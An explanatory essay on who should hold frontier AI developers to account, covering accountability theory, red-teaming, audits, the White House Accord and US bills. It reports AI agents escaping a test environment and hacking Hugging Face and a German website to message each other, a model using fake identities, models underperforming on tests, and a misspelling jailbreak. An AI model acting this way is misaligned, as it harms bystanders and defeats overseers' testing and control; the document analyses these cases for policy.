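# Who should hold AI developers to account: companies, regulators, red-teamers or the public

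## What it means to hold an AI developer accountable

AI accountability concerns who can make the builders of AI answer for what they build, and what happens if their answer is inadequate. These builders are mostly developers, companies that train AI models and decide whether to release them. The debate centres on the few that make frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. These companies usually know far more about their models than anyone else does. Users, insurers and legislators carry much of the risk, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that they have little means of checking it.

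When a test shows that a model is dangerous, somebody has to decide whether to repair it, warn people, withdraw it or compensate anyone it has harmed. People disagree about who that should be, and some of the disagreement arises only because they use "accountable" and "responsible" to mean several different things.

### An actor and a forum

Much of the literature on algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper in which the political scientist Mark Bovens set out a deliberately narrow test of whether European Union bodies were accountable. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI developer, the forum could be a court, a parliamentary committee, an inspectorate, a professional body or the press.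 These forums apply different criteria, so one may accept conduct that another condemns.

Much of what is called accountability fails this test. A developer that publishes a two-hundred-page safety report is being transparent, but it is not yet accountable if no specific person or body can question the report and act on the answers. Consulting the public before a launch also fails the test, because it only informs the decision to launch, and accountability requires reviewing that decision after it is made.

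Bovens's definition of accountability requires that sanctions be possible, though not that they be used, because without that possibility the actor is merely volunteering information. He then softens "sanctions" to "consequences", with ombudsmen in mind, since in many countries they cannot punish anyone but can expose bad conduct and leave parliament to apply pressure. An outside tester with no legal powers could be part of an accountability relation in the same way, provided that some other body acts on what the tester finds.

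The obligation to explain need not come from law. Bovens also accepts self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits. That is generous when applied to AI because, according to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders who see non-public information typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely learns.

In everyday use, people also call an organisation "accountable" as praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality of the organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call the organisation to account. A scrupulous company can have the virtue even if nobody outside it can call it to account.

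An actor can be held accountable without having caused the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four senses of responsibility: being a cause of an event, having duties that come with a role, being liable to a legal penalty, and deserving moral blame. It defines causes broadly, as any necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring the event about. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write the code for a cyberattack, the criminal, the developer, the company that rented out the computers and the chatbot may all be causes. But Porter and colleagues deny that the chatbot can bear moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and, on their account, it cannot choose to act otherwise.

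Porter and colleagues treat causation as a precondition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, notes that the law can make an exception and hold a party vicariously responsible for something it did not help cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. Accountability can be even further removed from the immediate cause. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out that a society may designate someone as accountable because they have the money to pay, sit at the top of a hierarchy, or are the only ones able to explain what happened.

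A developer meets all of those descriptions, which is one reason to hold the company accountable rather than its engineers. The other is what Bovens and others call the problem of many hands. Hundreds of people shape a model, some leave before it ships, and an outsider can seldom work out who contributed what. A forum that holds the whole organisation to account does not need to know this.

### Six tasks inside one word

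When people ask who should be responsible for AI safety, they mostly mean role-responsibility, Hart's term for the duties attached to a role. Those duties can be divided into at least six tasks. One case that illustrates them is a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but complies when someone misspells the request.

- Setting the standard: someone decides that no public model may give usable help with chemical weapons.
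- Testing: someone spends a week trying to extract such help and discovers the misspelling trick.
- Fixing: engineers retrain the model or add a filter that catches misspelt requests.
- Disclosing: someone tells the government, rival developers or the public that the flaw existed.
- Stopping: someone takes the model offline, or holds back its release, until the fix works.
- Paying: someone compensates the victims of an attacker who found the trick first.

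A company executive who says that the developer is responsible for safety probably means that it should test its systems and fix problems. A lawyer for an injured family can use the same sentence to mean that the developer should pay compensation. The two will seem to agree until someone sues. People can also seem to disagree when they are talking about different parts of accountability. Brundage and colleagues can sound opposed to regulation because they would rather have private auditors than government officials examine developers, but they also give governments a key role in setting standards and enforcing them after a violation.

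Porter and colleagues offer some criteria for judging whether a duty sits with the right party. Two are most relevant here. The party must be able to carry out the duty with the powers and support it has, and the duty must not conflict with its other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer ordered to deliver a product on time when it is not yet acceptably safe. A developer that tests its own model while facing a launch date has the same conflict on a larger scale. An outside tester has no launch date to meet, but it fails the first criterion if the duty is to stop a release, because it lacks the power to do so.

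### Red-teaming, benchmarks and audits

The best-known method of testing is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the idea to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government, used red for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, brought the practice to computing in the 1980s with teams that acted as attackers against classified systems. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red-teaming has lost part of the military practice, in which red teams attacked the assumptions behind a plan before anyone had carried it out, because AI red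 teams mostly attack finished models.

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, divides red-teaming into four stages. First, a team forms and picks a target, such as content that promotes eating disorders. Second, it writes attacks and runs them. It might ask the model to play a character who never refuses, or put a forbidden question after a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers similar ones. Third, it counts the successes, often as an attack success rate, the share of all prompts that produced the harm. Fourth, the developer acts on the findings. Ofcom says red-teaming fixes nothing by itself, and experts told it that some firms skip the last stage because they are eager to launch.

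Many different groups do the attacking. Developers use teams of their own staff and also bring in outsiders. OpenAI invited 50 specialists to attack GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each before its release in 2023, and Anthropic paid 324 online workers who produced nearly 40,000 attacks over eight months. Public exercises, such as the one at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, are open to anyone who attends. Other outsiders act on their own initiative, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did when it tested six popular chatbots.

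A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts and scores the answers, usually by machine, so that anyone can compare one model with another. Red-teamers instead change their prompts as they go to exploit any weakness they find. They find things that a fixed list misses, but their results are harder to compare. A model with a 5% attack success rate may be safer than one with 10%, or its red-teamers may have tried less hard. "Evaluation" covers both methods and any other activity that measures the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it.

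An audit examines a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. The auditor may well read red-team results, but will also want to know whether the developer tested what it said it tested, whether it fixed what it found, and who approved the release. A red team needs a target but no standard to judge it against. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) cite an older warning from the security literature that people who mistake red-teaming for an audit may end up with less information about weaknesses. That seems plausible, since staff speak more freely to a colleague hunting for bugs than to an inspector grading them.

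### What a failed attack proves

If one prompt makes a model explain how to build a weapon, that attack proves the model has a flaw, however well it behaves on other prompts. A failed attack proves much less, because the claim that a model has no such flaw covers every prompt anyone might type. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the problem as people mistaking an indicator for a guarantee.

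If testers draw 40,000 requests at random from ordinary use and see no failures, they still cannot rule out a true failure rate of about 3/40,000, or 0.0075%, with 95% confidence. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^40,000, where *p* is the true failure rate, and it stays above 5% for any *p* up to about that size. On a service that answers a billion requests a day, a rate of 0.0075% would mean 75,000 failures daily. Attackers would raise that number, because they search for requests that cause failures and share the ones they find.

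In practice, red-teaming exercises also test some kinds of harm far more thoroughly than others. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers with little time kept returning to the kinds that were easiest to provoke, so the difficult ones could go untested. Most exercises test a model alone, though in use it may have access to a web browser, a company's files or other software. Findings can also go out of date within a month, because a new version of the model or a change to its filters can make it more or less safe. A more recent concern is that models may strategically underperform on tests, which would make the results falsely reassuring. Brundage and colleagues expect this to become more likely as models grow more capable.

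This matters because people use red-team results not only to find bugs but also as evidence that a product is fit for release. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises from the early years of the current AI boom, including those on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. All six found harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision against release. Public accounts of the repairs often gave too little detail to tell whether they had worked. Six public cases are a small and unrepresentative sample, and developers have since sometimes restricted releases. OpenAI, for example, limited the release of Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. Still, in the six cases, a developer could truthfully say it had red-teamed a product even though it had found serious problems and released it anyway.

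A standard that requires red-teaming without giving details requires very little. It has to specify who attacks the model, with what access and for how long, and what happens after an attack succeeds. A clean result is real evidence if a strong team had weeks of access to the unprotected model, but not if people without relevant expertise spent an afternoon on it. Both results can be reported in the same words, so an outsider who reads only the summary cannot tell them apart.

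### Four candidates

The developer knows the most about its models because it holds the training data, the internal logs and the models it has not released. It can also fix or withdraw a model the same day without anyone's permission. But it profits from release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside such companies to narrow their scope or sign off early. A company of software engineers may also be poor at foreseeing what a fraudster or a lonely teenager will do with its product, however well it knows the model.

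Only a regulator can have the legal power to demand documents, impose fines and forbid a release, and a legislature decides how much of that power it gets. Its knowledge depends on what developers hand over and on the skill of its staff, whom private firms can easily offer higher pay. Governments can still build expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed.

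An independent evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. How much it can learn depends on its access, which can range from typing prompts like any customer to inspecting the model's internal parameters and interviewing staff. An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them, which no single company can do. But it can compel a developer to do almost nothing unless a law or contract gives it that power. Feffer and colleagues write that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams that might recommend it usually lack the power to block it.

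The public, meaning users, injured people, journalists and campaign groups, sees the model used at a scale and in situations that no test reproduces. It often notices a harm before anyone else, but is also often the last to learn the cause. It can sue, vote, complain and switch to a competitor. Bovens doubted that public panels and interest groups were full forums, since they often cannot pass judgement or impose a sanction. A single user facing an AI company has even less power than a panel.

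Whoever takes over a task from another of the four becomes an actor who needs a forum, so moving tasks between them does not solve the accountability problem. An auditor who misses a flaw should have to explain why, and so should a regulator who approved the model. Likewise, a developer could perform all six tasks conscientiously and remain unaccountable if nobody outside the company could ask how it had done them.

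As of December 2026, the United States has not settled how to divide responsibility for holding AI developers to account. Six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. California has begun to regulate the auditors. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but none has become law.

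## The case for leaving it to the companies

Developers already write most of their own safety standards, run most of the tests and decide what to release, and the Trump administration wants them to continue. On 29 September 2026, the president met technology executives at the White House and told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump argued that the companies have every reason to be careful. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on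 AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

Most people who hold this view accept some oversight. The best-known of them accept outside auditors, and some agree that courts should punish a company that does damage. They object to new rules that would take the decision to build or release a model away from the company.

### The power to hold a product back

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that train and run the largest AI models. "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," he told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview that Dina (2026) described in *'Don't ship the product'*. Klein had asked about an incident involving OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huang saw two engineering failures: the testers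 had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had adequately told the agents which ways of reaching their goal were off limits. Only the developer's own engineers can correct either failure.

Huang rejects developers' claims that they are powerless. In the same interview, which TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) also covered, he called them "companies with agency" and said any of them can decline to launch a product it thinks is unsafe. He thinks a company that says it cannot contain its experiments should be shut down. He also thinks that civil and possibly criminal liability already give companies a strong motive for care, and that governments should apply existing laws. In remarks that appear in Business Today's *'If you're not confident... don't release it'*, he added that market forces are already at work and that no new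 regulation is necessary.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expects customers to supply much of the pressure. He said in a statement quoted by Business Today that trust and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) are becoming the main differences between models, and that a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. This is especially plausible for agents, because a firm that gives an agent access to its email and accounts has good reason to pay more for one that behaves as intended.

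But customers mostly protect their own interests. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the damage fell on a bystander, and OpenAI's customers may not have noticed anything wrong. Such harm costs the developer money only if the victim sues, a government acts or bad publicity drives customers away. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that other people bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions.

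The best recent evidence for Huang's view comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 the company cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because its own tests showed that the model fell short of its safety standards, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). None of the six early red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had led to such a decision. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, after a summer of incidents and a day before the White House meeting, and outsiders can't tell from a single cancellation how many doubtful models companies have released. But the cancellation does show that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of its own tests.

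Huang has also offered to act as a check himself. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers who build unsafe AI*, reported that Huang said Nvidia would stop supplying a customer that was building unsafe AI, within limits he set out. Few regulators could threaten anything so damaging. However, Nvidia would be punishing its own best customers, and Huang's preferred remedy for unsafe AI is to accelerate. He also expects the computing power that developers use for evaluation to grow perhaps tenfold, which would help safety but also greatly benefit Nvidia.

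### Knowledge that outsiders lack

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, makes a more technical argument in its report on third-party assessments. It supports such assessments "where appropriate" but says they can only complement a company's internal safety work, not replace it. Internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they built them. An employee who tests a new model may know what data it was trained on, how its predecessor failed and which filter the team added last week. An outsider has to reconstruct this from documents the developer supplies.

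The Forum describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's results, for example by rerunning a test on which the model scored just below a danger threshold. They can test the same safety claim with their own methods, as METR does for models that work autonomously and Apollo Research does for models that scheme against their developers. They can also lend expertise, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design a test that the company could not have designed alone.

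In each case the Forum would give assessors only the information they need, and would protect training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies have a commercial interest in this secrecy, but it also has a safety benefit, because a thief who obtained the weights could run the model without the developer's filters.

The Forum also doubts that there are enough outside assessors to rely on. Few organisations can carry out a rigorous and secure assessment, few people understand both AI and biological weapons, and without technical standards two assessors may design their tests so differently that nobody can compare the results.

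These are good reasons for developers to do most of the testing, but weaker reasons for letting a developer decide whether anyone else checks its work. "Where appropriate" gives the developer that decision if the developer also judges what is appropriate. The Forum itself reports that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the company ran the test or biases in how it scored the answers. The people who designed a test are badly placed to notice such mistakes, however well they know the model.

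### Speed, and the danger of writing rules early

A developer can fix or withdraw a flawed model within hours, while a regulator first has to hear about the flaw, confirm it, and perhaps give the company a chance to respond. Legislatures are slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He observes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

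Slow rule-makers may also write the wrong rules. A regulator who had drafted detailed testing rules in 2023 would probably have required developers to check what a chatbot says. Models then could not act coherently as agents, as Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so the rules would have barely covered a swarm of agents breaking out of a test. Companies would still have had to comply, and obsolete tests might have taken up staff time needed for new ones. The Frontier Model Forum wants testing methods to advance in parallel with longer-term standards, partly so that companies can change their practices quickly.

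The danger is real for detailed rules, but much smaller for a requirement to report serious incidents or to follow whatever safety plan the company has published, because neither depends on a particular method of testing. The argument from speed also doesn't settle who should act if a developer could stop a model within hours but prefers not to. Amodei, though impatient with political institutions, argues in the same policy that government should have the authority to intervene when a company deploys a system that poses significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Speed doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

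### The White House Accord, layer by layer

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the fullest attempt so far to put this view into practice. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page document. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch, but his company is not among the six.

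The Accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must not hack into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. These employees check that the controls work and see that someone fixes any problems.
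3. An external auditor or evaluator. This outsider independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

Several groups have a chance to catch a flaw like the one in the chatbot that answers a nerve-agent request when it is misspelt. The filter that should have caught the request is part of the first layer. The internal team ought to discover that misspellings defeat the filter, and the external auditor ought to notice if the team never looked. The board committee, which can overrule managers who want to launch, ought to ask why the repair is taking so long.

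The company decides what "as intended" means. If it designed its filter to catch only correctly spelt requests, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter was working as intended. The four layers do not require the auditor to judge whether the controls are good enough or the model is safe to release.

The Accord also contains no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding", as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It does not establish a common or government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so each company can choose its own auditor. The signatories are to meet regularly to work out the standards, which the Accord leaves open. Of the six tasks, the Accord assigns testing and fixing to each company and standard-setting to the companies together.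 None of its four layers requires a company to tell the public what an auditor found, withdraw a model or compensate anyone.

Even so, the third layer was a concession by the administration. Its officials had been suspicious of the leading outside evaluators, and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland. The companies conceded less, since several had already promised to use independent evaluators. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time". In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

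For two months the Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, according to the broadcaster CNA. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

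These dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing. They are less useful for judging the quality of what a company does, since it can meet the December deadline with either a weak auditor or a strong one. The order is also odd, because the auditors may be in place a month before the minimum standards for the controls they are supposed to examine. Companies previously signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023, with mixed results.

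### Losing ground to a careless rival

The main theoretical objection to self-policing is that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each could spend three more months on safety tests. If both do, neither gains on the other. If only one does, its rival has the newer model on sale for three months and takes some of its customers. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company is better off skipping the tests whatever the other does. But both would be better off if both ran the tests than if neither did, because they would divide the market in the same way with less risk of a disaster.

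The dilemma disappears if customers can tell which company was careful and prefer to buy from it. Zuckerberg is in effect betting that they can and will. He seems more likely to be right about everyday misbehaviour, which customers see for themselves, than about rare catastrophes, which they cannot foresee and which would mostly harm other people.

Amodei's objection carried unusual force because it came from inside the industry. In his September essay he wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to help build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. His second was a fear that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network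 of hijacked computers.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that the other two require coordination across the industry and the world. This division fits the objection well, because a company would lose little ground by admitting evaluators but could lose a great deal by slowing down alone.

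Huang rejects the claim that competition puts each AI company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. When Klein read him that claim, from a letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI labs, Huang replied that nobody is pushing the labs to ship untested products. He is right that a company can always hold back. But the employees' complaint was that holding back alone hurts a company, so it may have strong reasons not to do so even if it is entirely free to.

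In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says competition can also raise standards, and describes how Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top". When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in the practice. This mechanism is believable, though the evidence is one executive's account of his own firm's influence. Amodei also admits that a company has most influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

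In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but objects to trusting him with the remedy. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf argues that the way to change how companies behave is to change their incentives through regulation.

### Grading each other's homework

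Companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to be careful together. If they all spend the extra three months on tests, none loses customers by doing so. Each would need a way to check that the others had kept their word, and Amodei presents embedded evaluators as the way to do this. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would admit them too. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but he doubted research would slow and thought companies might instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a much weaker agreement. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, so limiting public releases would not by itself have prevented it.

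After the White House lunch, Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", which he thought a lot better than each company grading its own, The Korea Times reported. Under the Accord's four layers, however, the companies do not inspect each other's models. They meet to agree on a standard, and each then hires an outsider to inspect its own models. This arrangement lacks the main advantage of review by rivals, who would be knowledgeable and eager to find each other's mistakes. The companies also share an interest in setting a standard that all of them can pass.

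Competition law makes a stricter agreement difficult, because rivals who jointly hold back their products come under suspicion. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving. Crowell & Moring warn that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The companies' answer to the competition objection therefore depends partly on the state, if only for permission. An agreement among six companies also does not bind any others.

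Amodei's November sequel goes beyond asking for permission and proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

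## The case for government standards and the power to stop a model

Many people who want a law trust the companies much less than Amodei does. On 16 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate. They asked for the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They argued that companies' voluntary promises of transparency reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also called for compulsory independent audits and asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

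Two arguments support government standards and the power to stop a model. The first is about who has the right to decide, and it would hold even if developers judged every risk correctly. The second is that only a state has the power to make every developer open its records, follow the same rules and, if necessary, stop.

### Who may choose a risk for other people

Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, a patient whose hospital loses its records to an escaped AI agent has not agreed to the risk, and may never have used the product. A developer cannot ask permission from everyone its model might harm. The nearest substitute is a rule made by people whom the public chose and can remove, which is how democracies decide how much a factory may pollute. On this argument, a company's directors, who answer mainly to its shareholders, have no authority to decide how much danger everyone else should accept,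 however good their judgement.

At least one developer accepts most of this. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its June blueprint for a federal law, that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and that no single lab, company or interest group should decide how fast AI advances. OpenAI also has something to gain, because it asks Congress in the blueprint to override state laws on frontier safety and leave one national set of rules.

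Most Americans seem to want more AI regulation than they have. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Legislators can't learn from either result which rules to write, because a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about rogue agents could have given the exit poll the same answer.

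Voters also have only weak control over regulators. They don't elect the official who would review a model, and each election settles hundreds of other questions too. Still, they can remove a legislator who neglected AI safety, but they can't remove Sam Altman. A harder problem is that the risk crosses borders. In May 2026 OpenAI's models hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for each other, as Irwin (2026) recounts in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. Germans can't vote in American elections, so the argument from consent gives their own government a claim to regulate American developers too.

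### What only a state can compel

The two government bodies that already test frontier models, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), both depend on developers' cooperation. CAISI works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Such cooperation can still produce unwelcome findings, and Irwin mentions an AISI report of an Anthropic model adopting several fake identities. But a tester that relies on a company's cooperation learns little about what the company withholds. OpenAI officials had known about the German incident for weeks before Reuters revealed it.

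A law can also end the prisoner's dilemma that puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made this case in October, saying the industry had too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem" to police itself (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). He had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that Congress must require them at all companies.

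A compulsory rule works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now before Congress, sets ordinary fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It places its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $9 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation would add about 11% to the smallest of these companies' development costs, and a company that expected to win a large market by launching early might pay it. Defying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, which at the maximum would more than double those costs, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

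Stopping a model is the task the state has the strongest claim to, because neither an evaluator nor a customer can order a company to switch one off. The company must also be technically able to obey the order. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

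### OpenAI's proposal for a test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has enough staff and equipment. CAISI would examine what the model can do and whether its safeguards work, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them.

CAISI could not approve or block the release. If it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked people or computers, the developer could launch without penalty. OpenAI argues that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, but would leave each decision to deploy with the developer.

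This design is defensible. Like Bovens's ombudsmen, CAISI could have influence without the power to punish, and a company may be more candid with a tester who cannot cancel its product. But someone else must then apply the pressure, and OpenAI suggests that legal liability for severe harms would supply some of it. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objected that the blueprint states liability as a single principle and leaves out the workable standard on which the rest depends. It also observed that the evaluation requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Under the missed-deadline rule, Congress could in effect repeal the requirement by cutting the agency's budget.

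### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Two rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private evaluators that examine developers under government oversight.

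| | Who tests | Who sets the safety standard | How the government can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | IVOs | No binding federal safety standard | By order, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | IVOs | The new regulator establishes the evaluations | By withholding the approval that every advanced model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside each company | The government | The Commerce Secretary can refuse a release or order an emergency halt |

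In the example of the chatbot that answers a misspelt nerve-agent request, the SAFE draft would give government evaluators a chance to find the flaw before the company's own staff began using the model, and would bar its release if it failed the government's standard. Under MONITOR, an IVO would look for the flaw, and the model would stay off the market until it was approved. Under FRONTIER, an IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, but the release could go ahead unless the government stepped in. The bills therefore differ most when officials are slow or undecided, because delay would keep the model off the market under MONITOR but allow its release under FRONTIER.

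The July version of FRONTIER shows how such an intervention might work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary determination, or for 90 days after a full written finding. The Secretary could renew the order only by making a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

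The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. Harm that builds up one user at a time, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm, would never reach that threshold. The benchmark for IVOs is whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so someone optimistic about AI-designed medicines could pass almost any model.

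Even supporters of the July bill saw gaps. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and so has a stake in it, wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations and would override state safeguards.

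The July bill that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. Her revised outline, released on 19 November, would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement, as a catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues list new disclosure and audit duties on that subject, along with wider incident reporting. Trahan may have lost Obernolte's support over the changes, as he has not formally joined the new version.

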